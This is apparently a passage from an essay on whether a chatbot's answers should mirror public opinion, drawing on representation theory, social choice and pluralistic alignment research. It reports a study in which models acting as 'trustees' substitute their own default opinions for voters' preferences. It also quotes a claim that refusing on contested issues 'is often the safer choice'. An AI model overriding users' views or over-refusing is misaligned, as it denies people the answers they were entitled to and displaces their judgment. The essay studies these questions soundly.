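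A developer could instead simulate an assembly by having a model play many citizens who argue with one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this and found that the simulated citizens gave reasoned, varied arguments and responded to one another, but that their opinions didn't reliably match those in national surveys. This could help a developer find arguments to include in an answer, but it would be a poor way to estimate how common each view is.

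### When resemblance matters

Anne Phillips, a British political theorist, defended quotas for women in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). She argued that parties offer their ideas in packages that leave some concerns out, and that representatives who have lived with those concerns can raise them anyway. Some of her opponents thought the sex of representatives shouldn't matter, and others took the demand for quotas to mean that any woman would do. In Asenbaum and Phillips's interview *The politics of presence revisited* (2023), Phillips says that having members of a group present and having competing ideas are "not exclusive alternatives".

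A chatbot that drew its list of views from party manifestos would leave out any view the parties left out. If no party in the invented country proposed taxing heirs, the chatbot would not tell users about the idea.

Mansbridge makes a more limited case. She agrees with the critics that representatives should be judged mainly by how well they serve people's interests, but argues that the benefits of resemblance outweigh its drawbacks under particular conditions.

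One condition is distrust between groups. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh was arguably the strongest Senate ally of the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed women equal rights in the US Constitution. He suggested wording based on the Fourteenth Amendment, but the campaigners rejected it as too weak. They distrusted him, and more so after a young male aide reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks his wording would have removed an uncertainty that later helped defeat the amendment, and that a woman senator might have persuaded the campaigners to accept it.

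Nobody can know whether she is right about that, but there is some broader evidence. Claudine Gay found that African American constituents were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was also African American. Elizabeth Haynes found no such effect for women, so the benefit of resemblance seems to depend on the group.

Users may likewise trust a chatbot more if its answers state their own view fairly. This is a reason to include minority views in every answer, because a chatbot that samples one view per conversation will often leave out the user's own. It is not a reason to make the chatbot imitate its users. Mansbridge calls it "pseudo-description" when politicians mimic a group they don't belong to, and her example is President Gerald Ford trying to eat a tamale to win over Mexican American voters in Texas. A chatbot that adopted a regional accent to discuss farm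 subsidies would do much the same.

Resemblance also matters when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken positions on it. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag through an amendment to an unrelated bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes to defeat the amendment. The flag hadn't been an issue in her election, and without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. *Contingent Yes Revisited* gives the Black Maternal Health Caucus in Congress as a later example.

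This argument applies to chatbots, but it counts against copying a poll. A poll cannot measure support for a concern that no pollster has asked about. A model may have been trained on something an affected person wrote about that concern, and if so, its answers can include it. The developer then has to allow answers to include views that have no measured support.

Mansbridge's remaining conditions are that a society once treated a group as unfit to rule, and that members of the group don't regard the government as legitimate. When Black people and women hold office, everyone can see that they are able to govern, and members of those groups may feel more included. A chatbot that reports their opinions doesn't put anyone in office, so most of this argument doesn't apply to it. But leaving out a group's views can still suggest that they don't matter. Phillips writes that presence conveys "who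 does and who does not count as a full member of society", and millions of people may read a chatbot's answers.

### The costs of resemblance

Mansbridge's main worry about giving selected groups more representatives is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share one nature and therefore one outlook. She recommends making room for disagreement within each group. Phillips thinks critics overstate the risk, because we all know so many different women and men that generalisations about them soon fail. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a user who asks what Muslims think about abortion may not know any Muslims, and would then have no experience to correct an answer that gave them all one opinion.

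Mansbridge expects that legislators chosen at random, to make the assembly a true sample of the public, would be less skilled than elected ones. A chatbot largely avoids this problem, since a capable model can explain a common view better than most people who hold it. But its answer then no longer reflects how those people reason, which Adams's portrait was supposed to do.

Voters can also become less watchful of representatives who resemble them. One Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that Black voters were too loyal to their incumbents to monitor them. Users who believe a chatbot mirrors the public might likewise stop checking its answers. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, adds that attention to legislators' backgrounds can distract citizens from whether those legislators make good policy. A developer focused on matching survey percentages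 could similarly neglect whether the answers explain anything.

### A speaker whom nobody elected

Voters authorise representatives by electing them and hold them to account by deciding whether to re-elect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists authorisation and accountability as the two parts of what Pitkin called formalistic representation. A chatbot has neither. People choose to use it because it is cheap or helps them with their work, but that choice gives it no right to speak for the public. Each person can stop using it, but the public as a whole cannot vote it out.

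*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses proposals that come closer to authorisation, in which a model learns to predict one person's political preferences and acts for that person in a democratic process. One project tried to make such predictions using survey data from Brazil's 2022 election. A person could knowingly appoint an agent like this and dismiss it if it misrepresented them. Members of the public have not appointed a general-purpose chatbot that answers in their name, and they cannot dismiss it.

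Some theorists think representation doesn't require an election. Saward, in *The representative claim*, treats representation as a claim to speak for others. On this account, a developer who advertises a chatbot as reflecting public opinion is making a claim that the public can accept or reject. The public can judge this claim only if the developer publishes the reference population and the surveys behind the answers, though publishing them wouldn't give the public power over the developer.

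Phillips insists that even representatives who speak from their own experience must be accountable. They still have to defend some of the ideas they were elected on, and may need to hold back on concerns that have since become more important to them. In her account, resemblance supplements the bond between voters and their representatives, and a chatbot has no such bond.

### Burke's trustee

The main alternative to the mirror is the trustee, a representative who uses their own judgement about what is good for people. The best-known defender of this view is the politician and writer Edmund Burke. When Bristol elected him to Parliament in 1774, another member for the city said voters could give their representatives binding instructions. Burke replied in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative owes voters his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices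 it to your opinion".

Burke accepted that constituents' wishes should have great weight. But he described Parliament as a deliberative assembly of one nation, whose members should seek the good of the whole, and he objected to any system in which "the determination precedes the discussion". A chatbot that follows the majoritarian standard is open to the same objection, because a poll has determined its conclusion before the user offers an argument.

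According to Pitkin, Burke believed that interests are objective, independent of anyone's opinion. If so, a wise trustee can discover them. That is plausible for a question like whether a vaccine is safe, but much less so for contested questions.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested the difference on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 varied American voters. As a delegate, a representative who follows constituents' wishes, each model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how much the voter would benefit from each choice. In one version the model gave a score u_t from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added them up as

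U(α) = Σ α^t u_t, for t = 0 to 5,

where α is between 0 and 1 and a higher value gives the future more weight. The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. The other version combined one short-term and one long-term score.

On policies where experts largely agree, the trustee usually moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. On contested policies it moved towards the model's own default opinion, which the researchers had recorded separately. When long-term interests had most of the weight, agreement with the default rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

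The change was greatest for Republican voters, whose agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 19 to 62 percent, while Democrats' agreement fell from 92 to 86 percent. Part of this contrast arises because Democrats had little room to move closer, but the gap between the parties still shrank from 73 points to 24 as the trustee replaced much of the voters' disagreement with the model's opinion.

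The study used invented voters, so it cannot show whether real people would have been better off. Its trustee also served each voter's own interests, whereas Burke's was meant to serve the whole nation. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, but more capable models may still have the problem, because each company's larger model drifted further towards its default than the smaller one did.

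Fulay and colleagues argue that if an AI acts as a trustee, its users should know. Burke told Bristol's voters what kind of representative he would be right after they elected him. He then acted against their wishes on trade with Ireland and other matters. By 1780 they were so discontented that he could not win re-election, and he withdrew.

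## Building an answer in proportion to opinion

A developer who would rather follow the public's opinions than act as its trustee still needs a way to make the AI's answers proportional to those opinions. The AI can either sample one view per conversation or divide a single answer among the views.

### Sampling one view per conversation

A sampling model should meet the condition for distributional pluralism,

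P_model(y | x) ≈ P_population(y | x).

For the inheritance tax, that means probabilities close to 0.54 for abolishing it (A), 0.30 for keeping it (B), 0.10 for raising it (C) and 0.06 for taxing heirs instead (D).

Total variation distance measures how far a model is from meeting the condition:

TV = ½ Σ_y |P_model(y | x) − P_population(y | x)|.

This is the share of users who would have to receive a different view to make the proportions right. A model whose answers always support abolition has a distance of ½ × (0.46 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.06), or 0.46. A model that gives the four views 64, 26, 7 and 3 percent of the time has a distance of 0.10, even though it gives D half as often as it should. A developer who cares about small minorities should also divide each view's share of the answers by its share of the population and look at the lowest ratio, which here is 0.5.

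If 1,000 people ask a perfectly calibrated model about the tax, about 60 of them will get D, though the number will usually fall between 45 and 75. The model simply tells those people that the government should tax heirs.

### Drawing a citizen from a hat

Sampling works as if the developer drew a citizen at random for each conversation and let that person answer. Social choice theorists, who study rules for turning individual preferences into collective decisions, call the electoral version random dictatorship. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one and adopting its first choice.

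The attraction of this rule is that nobody gains by lying. Suppose A had 44 percent, B 40, C 10 and D 6, and a majoritarian chatbot gave everyone the leading view. People who want to raise the tax (C) and would hate to see it abolished (A) would then gain by telling the pollster they want to keep it as it is (B), because that puts B ahead with 50 percent. If the chatbot samples its answers in proportion to opinion, the same lie only moves some answers from these people's favourite view to their second choice.

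Gibbard considered every rule that takes voters' rankings, without ties, and gives each alternative a probability of winning. He called a rule strategy-proof if no voter can expect a better result from a false ranking than from a true one. He proved that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either counts only one voter's ballot or can choose only between two fixed alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives, and the rule must never pick one when every voter prefers the same other one, the only rules left draw one voter, the dictator, by lottery with fixed odds and choose that voter's favorite. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) points out that treating all voters equally then means giving each the same chance of being the dictator.

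Later work ruled out some ways around this result. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) proved that the more reliably a strategy-proof rule avoids dominated alternatives, meaning those that everyone ranks below the same other alternative, the closer it must come to random dictatorship. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) examined rules that only have to resist lies from voters with certain preferences. It found that if those voters are nearly indifferent between their two favourite alternatives, no rule that never chooses a dominated alternative can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

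Gibbard himself called lotteries of this sort "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". A single draw could impose D on a country where 94 percent of adults prefer something else. This criticism applies less to a chatbot, because its draws bind nobody and roughly even out over many conversations.

But strategy-proofness also matters less for a chatbot. People have a reason to lie to a pollster only if they expect their replies to affect what the chatbot tells others, and few survey respondents would think of that today. Random dictatorship also ignores everything below a person's first choice. Nearly everyone who wants to abolish or raise the tax might accept keeping it (B) as a compromise, but B would still appear in only 30 percent of conversations.

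### Dividing one answer by formula

If every user gets the same answer, the developer has to give each opinion a whole number of sentences, much as an election official has to give each party a whole number of seats in parliament. The developer can use the same formulas to allocate sentences that officials use to allocate seats.

Most of them hand out seats one at a time. Under the D'Hondt method, officials divide each party's votes by one more than the number of seats it already has, so the divisors are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The party with the highest result gets the next seat (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2024). The Sainte-Laguë method uses 1, 3, 5 and so on, which the Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group, describes as slightly more proportional. Under Sainte-Laguë, a party's result falls faster after each seat it wins, so smaller parties win seats sooner.

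In a ten-sentence answer about the inheritance tax, Sainte-Laguë gives the first sentence to A, which has 54. A's result then falls to 54/3, or 18, so B gets the second sentence with 30. B falls to 10, and A gets the third sentence with 18 and the fourth with 10.8. B and C, both on 10, get the next two, and A gets the seventh with 7.7. The last three go to A, B and D, which all have 6. D'Hondt instead gives A a sixth sentence and D none.

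| Sentences in the answer | Sainte-Laguë (A/B/C/D) | D'Hondt (A/B/C/D) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3/1/0/0 | 3/1/0/0 |
| 6 | 3/2/1/0 | 4/2/0/0 |
| 10 | 5/3/1/1 | 6/3/1/0 |
| 20 | 11/6/2/1 | 11/6/2/1 |

Sainte-Laguë is a better choice than D'Hondt for a chatbot. Germany stopped using D'Hondt for its federal parliament in 1987, mainly because it put smaller parties at a disadvantage, according to the federal returning officer's explainer *Distribution of seats according to d’Hondt*. Giving large parties extra seats can make it easier to form a government, but that benefit doesn't apply to a chatbot's answer.

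The length of the answer matters more than the formula. In a four-sentence answer, both methods leave out C and D, which together have the support of 16 percent of adults. The Hare/Niemeyer method, which replaced D'Hondt in Germany, rounds each view's exact share (2.16, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.24 sentences) down to a whole number and gives the leftover sentence to the view with the largest fraction. The result is 2/1/1/0, which includes C but still leaves out D. A developer can avoid most of the rounding by counting words instead, but D then gets six words of a 100-word answer, enough to name the proposal but not to explain it.

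### Thresholds and floors

A developer can also set a minimum level of support and leave out any view below it, just as many countries give no seats in parliament to parties below a certain share of the vote. Otherwise a long answer would have to mention every view held by just a few respondents. Sorensen and colleagues, who defined the three kinds of pluralism, suggest such a threshold as one way to decide which answers count as reasonable.

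A threshold of 5 percent keeps D in the answer, but sampling error could remove it. If 6 percent of adults really hold a view, about one in twelve surveys of 1,000 people will put its support below 5 percent, and the view would then disappear from every answer until the next survey. A developer can prevent this by removing a view only after its support has fallen below the threshold in several surveys. A threshold above 6 percent excludes D and raises the other three shares to about 57, 32 and 11 percent.

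A floor does the opposite by guaranteeing at least one sentence to every view that passes the threshold. The shorter the answer, the more a developer has to choose between keeping it proportional and including every view. In a ten-sentence answer, the floor changes nothing, because Sainte-Laguë already gives each of the four views at least one sentence. In a six-sentence answer, it changes the split from 3/2/1/0 to 3/1/1/1. In a four-sentence answer, every view gets one sentence, so the proportional standard gives the same result as a neutral one.

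### A statement for every large enough group

Formulas divide space among views that someone, usually a pollster, has already listed. Another method starts with what people write in their own words and finds a few statements to represent them. It relies on justified representation, an idea from the theory of committee elections. If n people elect k committee members, a group of n/k people who all approve of the same candidate is large enough to deserve a seat, so at least one person in the group should have an approved candidate on the committee.

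*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) adapts this to statements. The method matches each of the k statements to n/k of the n people, then checks whether any group has been ignored. A set of statements fails if at least n/k people would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level. Fish and colleagues call a set that passes "balanced" because each statement represents the same number of people.

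For the inheritance tax, a set of five statements guarantees one to any united group of 20 percent. C's supporters would need a set of ten to be guaranteed a statement, and D's would need a set of 17. But the two groups add up to 16 percent, so if both would endorse a statement that people who inherit large fortunes should pay more, a set of seven would guarantee them one good statement between them. A survey that treats C and D as rival answers would miss this common ground.

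A language model writes a statement that n/k people should rate highly, then predicts how each person would rate it. The method assigns the statement to the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings and repeats the process with the remaining people. Fish and colleagues proved that the resulting set always passes their test if the model writes and predicts perfectly. In practice, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o was poor at spotting groups of like-minded people, so they used a clustering algorithm for that step.

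A revised version of the paper reports an August 2024 trial of the method on the topic of abortion. A hundred US residents wrote down their views, and the method condensed these into five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights, one clearly opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked another hundred people to rate the statements and matched 20 people to each in the way that gave the highest ratings. Of these hundred people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

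Much of this success seems to come from the language model rather than the method. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's comments and asked for five statements, 78 people gave theirs a rating of "excellently" or "exceptionally". The largest ignored group the researchers could find had nine members with this simple request and five with the full method, both well below the 20 that would have failed the test. The full method still has the advantage that a developer can explain what it is supposed to guarantee, which is hard to do for a single prompt.

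Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. They consider it highly misleading to give each opinion one statement of equal length, because this hides how common each opinion is, even though it leaves nobody out. Their rule gives nine-tenths of the space to the opinion held by the nine. In general, when an answer of B words represents n people, a statement of c words needs about c × n/B supporters.

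They tested the method on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The method averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 on a six-point scale, while a single request to GPT-4o containing everyone's comments averaged between 2.8 and 3.1. A separate GPT-4o prompt produced these ratings, not the people who had written the comments, so they are weaker evidence than the abortion trial.

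Giving views equal space misleads readers only if they take it as a sign of equal support. A chatbot can prevent that by stating in one sentence what percentage of people hold each view, and its developer can then let it give unfamiliar views more space.

### Training a model to match a distribution

The simplest way to sample requires no training. The developer draws a view at random using the survey's percentages, then asks the model to write the case for it. This also helps because many models state percentages more accurately than they reproduce them across their answers. But it needs a survey on every question, and users ask about many things pollsters haven't covered. Researchers have therefore tried to train models whose answers follow the distribution of opinion without a new survey each time.

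Standard preference training cannot make a model answer in proportion to opinion, because even a slight lean among the judges leads the model to give the favored answer nearly every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the result is also unstable. When two answers split the judges almost evenly, the model can switch completely from one to the other if a few judges change their minds.

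They also show that comparing answers two at a time doesn't give enough information for exact proportionality. Suppose half of a population prefers abolishing the inheritance tax to keeping it, and keeping it to raising it, while the other half has the reverse order. Every pair of options then splits the population evenly. The same happens in a population where people hold all six possible orders in equal numbers. But keeping the tax is the first choice of a third of people in the second population and of nobody in the first.

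Kim and colleagues work around this with an upper limit. The share of people whose favourite is option i cannot be larger than u_i, the share who prefer i to its strongest rival. Their method gives each option the probability

π(i) = u_i / Σ_j u_j.

In both of these populations, every u_i is 0.5 and each option gets a third of the answers. That is the right share for the population with all six orders. In the divided population, each extreme gets only two-thirds of its proper share, and keeping the tax gets a third of the answers although it is nobody's first choice. No method that uses only paired comparisons can do much better in the worst case. With M options, no such method can guarantee every view more than 2/M of its proper share, which is half when there are four options.

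The method has a setting that gradually moves its results towards the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Kim and colleagues proved that no rule can always choose that option and also be even loosely proportional.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the most proportional version of the method gave every film at least 49 percent of its proper share on average, whereas standard preference training left at least one group with nothing. But people preferred its recommendations to random ones only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for standard training. The results for language models were weaker. When a small Qwen model was trained with the method to name favourite colours, the worst-served group got 9 percent of its share. On answers written for people with different levels of expertise, the lowest figure was 14 percent, barely above the 13 percent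 from an ordinary training method.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models (the models that score answers during preference training) instead of one. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. They measure the error as the average of

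(p̂ − p*)²,

where p̂ is the share of reward models and p* the share of people. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer, a single reward model has to side with one group or the other, so its error is at least 0.3², or 0.09. Ten equally weighted reward models can split seven to three and have no error at all.

A developer may need fewer than ten reward models. On four sets of preference data, two to four models together were more accurate than the best possible single one, and the gains levelled off at around six. The method requires data on how many judges chose each answer, but many training sets keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues tested reward models rather than finished chatbots, so their results don't show how well a chatbot trained this way would match opinion.

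Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model directly on survey percentages. The training minimised the cross-entropy

−Σ_y P_population(y | x) log P_model(y | x),

which is lowest when the two distributions are identical. Jo used a very small version of Meta's Llama, with about a billion parameters, and the US survey questions in OpinionQA. On questions the model hadn't seen in training, the average earth mover's distance from public opinion fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Simply making the untrained model less sure of all its answers, by one fixed amount, reduced the distance to 0.17.

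Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. The training brought its answers closer to public opinion in nearly every pairing of topics, most of all when the topics were related. Training on politics, for instance, helped a lot with questions about trust in institutions. This suggests that a developer might not need a survey on every question.

But the model learned to match the distribution only when it chose a letter from a list. Jo also asked it for its views on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference between its written replies before and after training. People ask chatbots for written replies, so this result matters more than the improved score. The training also made the model worse at general knowledge questions. A version trained on the game show *Family Feud*, where the answers are short phrases, began to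 tell jokes without punchlines.

Training on survey results isn't reliably better than estimating opinion without them, either. Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model on real opinion distributions with their own method, which uses no survey data and instead has a model imagine the perspectives of different demographic groups. On new questions, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from actual opinion ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 across the four models with fine-tuning, and from 0.27 to 0.29 with their method. Stronger models may do better, but nobody has yet shown that training can make a chatbot's written answers follow public opinion on contested questions.

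### Objections to proportional answers

The proportional standard gives harmful views their share of the answers. If 3 percent of a population want to expel a religious minority, a sampling chatbot will argue for expulsion in about 30 of every 1,000 conversations on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the answers to reasonable ones, and Halpern and colleagues offer a mathematical version of this remedy. They prove that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. But their test identifies views that are unusual rather than harmful, so it would remove an unpopular demand for equal rights and keep a popular prejudice. Somebody therefore has to judge which views are unacceptable on moral grounds.

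The danger is smaller when the chatbot divides one answer among the views. It can then say that a small minority favours expulsion and that others consider it a violation of basic rights, so no user sees only the case for expulsion.

Another objection is that this method treats a view's popularity as a reason for it. That 54 percent of adults want to abolish the inheritance tax is not an argument for abolishing it, yet it gives the arguments for abolition nine times as much room as the arguments for taxing heirs. A defender can reply that people live under laws they make together, so they need to know what their fellow citizens think and why. That is a good reason to report the percentages, but not to shorten the case for a less familiar proposal.

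Another objection to sampling is that it treats identical users differently. Two neighbours can ask the same question and get opposite recommendations. Neither has reason to suspect that chance decided the answer, and each may repeat it as the AI's view. People who keep asking will also see the chatbot contradict itself.

The best reply is that a lottery is fair in its own way, because every citizen's opinion has the same chance of supplying the answer. No view gets more than its share of the chatbot's total influence, as one would if the chatbot told everyone to abolish the tax. The developer could also have the chatbot disclose that it drew the view at random and how many people hold it. But once users know the chatbot could have given them three other views, most would presumably rather see all four. Dividing one answer among the views avoids the problem, since everyone can get the same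 text.

Halpern and colleagues think sampling is most valuable in creative work such as stories and images, where variety is welcome. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they don't want the model to express its own opinion or mirror the population, and they write that a neutral answer or even a refusal "is often the safer choice". They add that refusing too often makes a chatbot less useful, and that an answer that looks neutral can still favour one side through its framing.

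## Answering with the majority

Unlike sampling, the majoritarian standard gives everyone who asks the same answer. When there are only two options, one theorem supports majority rule as fair and another supports it as accurate, but both support it less strongly for a chatbot than for a legislature or a jury.

### May's theorem

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the rule must give a result for every combination of votes (universal domain). It must treat all voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap votes (anonymity). It must treat both options alike, so the result reverses if everyone's vote does (neutrality, in a narrower sense than in the neutral standard). And if some voters switch to an option that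 is winning or tied, while nobody else changes their vote, that option must win (positive responsiveness).

Giving experts two votes each violates anonymity. Keeping the inheritance tax unless two-thirds of voters want to abolish it violates neutrality, because it favours one option from the start.

The fourth condition, positive responsiveness, is harder to defend for a chatbot. It requires a tie to break when one voter switches sides. A chatbot that never takes sides treats all voters and both options alike, but it fails this condition because, in May's terms, it returns a tie whatever the votes are. A parliament needs a rule that breaks ties because it must either pass a bill or not. A chatbot can describe both sides, so its developer can reasonably reject the condition. Majority rule is then no longer the only rule that meets the remaining conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover lotteries,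 so it can't show that majority rule is fairer than sampling.

Majority rule also satisfies the most people. It therefore produces the largest total benefit if everyone gains equally from getting their way, but it may not when some people have more at stake. Suppose abolishing a tax would make 54 people better off by 1 each and another 46 worse off by 2 each. The majority would vote to abolish it, leaving the group worse off by 38 in total. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that the total is highest if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake.

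### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published an argument in 1785 that majorities tend to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of n voters has the same probability p of choosing the correct one, and the votes are independent. For an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

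where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

If three voters are each independently right 55 percent of the time, all three are right 16.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 40.8 percent of the time, so the majority is right about 57 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, that rises to about 84 percent, and with 1,001 to about 99.9 percent. But if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16 percent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

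The assumptions behind this reasoning are wrong, because they lead to an absurd conclusion. They imply that in a country with millions of adults, the 54 percent who want to abolish the inheritance tax are almost certainly right.

One assumption is that a correct answer exists independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this the theorems' central philosophical commitment. Some philosophers believe that questions of value have correct answers, but even if they are right, nobody can check whether voters find those answers more often than a coin toss would, so we can't tell whether the 84 percent or the 16 percent applies. People may also be answering different questions, if some vote for what is good for the country and others for what is good for their family.

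Voters' accuracy is easier to check on the factual parts of a contested question, and it may be poor. If most people wrongly believe that the inheritance tax falls on most families, a chatbot should consult the tax records rather than answer with the majority.

Independence fails even more often. People who vote by secret ballot can't copy one another's votes, but they may have read the same newspaper. Suppose 101 voters read three newspapers, with 34, 34 and 33 readers, and believe whatever their paper prints. If each paper is independently right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right whenever at least two papers are. This happens about 57 percent of the time, the same as with only three independent voters.

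Voters who judge for themselves can still share misleading evidence. Suppose the public evidence is sound 80 percent of the time and misleading the other 20 percent, and each voter has a 65 percent chance of being right when it is sound and a 15 percent chance when it is misleading. Each voter is still right 55 percent of the time on average. But a large crowd is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so adding voters can't make the crowd right more than 80 percent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. A chatbot that gives everyone the majority's view could worsen the problem by becoming a shared source itself.

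### Three or more views

With more than two options, "the view with the most support" can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three groups of voters, which works well for a new survey on the inheritance tax:

| Share of adults | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Abolish | Keep | Raise |
| 33% | Keep | Raise | Abolish |
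| 33% | Raise | Keep | Abolish |

Abolishing the tax is the most common first choice, so a chatbot that follows the plurality recommends it, although 66 percent of adults like it least. Keeping the tax beats abolishing it by 66 to 34 and beats raising it by 67 to 33. This makes it what social choice theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that wins all its head-to-head contests, and gives it a better claim to be the majority's choice. But most surveys ask only for people's favourite option, so a developer who relies on them can't identify the Condorcet winner.

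Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the options are to abolish the tax, keep it or tax heirs instead, and the country divides into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abolish | Tax heirs | Keep |
| 2 | Tax heirs | Keep | Abolish |
| 3 | Keep | Abolish | Tax heirs |

The third group might think that a lifetime record of everyone's inheritances would be worse than having no tax. Groups 1 and 3 prefer abolishing the tax to taxing heirs, groups 1 and 2 prefer taxing heirs to keeping the tax, and groups 2 and 3 prefer keeping it to abolishing it. Whichever option the chatbot recommends, there is another that two-thirds of people prefer. If the developer compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the order of the comparisons determines the answer.

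Such cycles may be uncommon. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that they cannot occur if the options lie on a single scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of people, the favourite of the person in the middle then beats every other option. Tax rates often fit this description, so a majoritarian developer should usually choose the median rate rather than the most popular one. A tax on heirs can produce a cycle because it is a different kind of tax rather than a higher or lower rate.

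### The vote hidden in preference training

A model can become roughly majoritarian without anybody choosing that standard. In preference training, the reward model gives each answer a score r, which the developer fits to the judges' choices so that

P(a judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a single score for everybody, and so treats disagreement between judges as noise.

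Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when judges want different things, the scores rank answers by Borda count, provided there is unlimited data and every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule in which voters give each option points according to its rank. Here it amounts to taking the share of judges who prefer an answer to each alternative and averaging those shares.

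Borda count and majority rule agree when there are two answers but can differ when there are more. In the original survey, 54 percent want to abolish the tax (A), 30 percent to keep it (B), 10 percent to raise it (C) and 6 percent to tax heirs (D). Suppose that the judges are a fair sample of adults, that everyone who opposes A ranks it last, and that B is the second choice of everyone who doesn't rank it first. A then gets 54 percent against each alternative, so its average is 54. B gets 46 percent against A, 90 against C and 94 against D, for an average of about 77. Preference training would therefore favour keeping the tax, even though most judges would rather abolish it. If the judges had compared only A and B, A would have won. With three or more answers, the winner may be a compromise that the majority likes less than its first choice, although Halpern and colleagues describe disagreement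 as collapsing "into the majority signal".

Borda count gives too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly, but some poorer students never learn about aid that could help them afford college.

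A single score cannot represent a cycle either, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls a "critical limitation" of this kind of training. In the cycle above, each option wins one contest with two-thirds and loses another with one-third, so all three get the same score. The training then doesn't push the model toward any of them, and its answer depends on whatever leaning it already had.

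### Preference collapse

The developer next trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. If β is the size of the penalty, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the trained model's.

Suppose the only two answers are to abolish the tax or to keep it, the reference model gives each answer half the time, and 54 percent of judges prefer abolishing it.

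| Penalty β | Share of answers that recommend abolition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| None | 100% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". Without a penalty, a majority of 51 percent is enough to eliminate the other answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result and adds that collapse affects underrepresented groups most.

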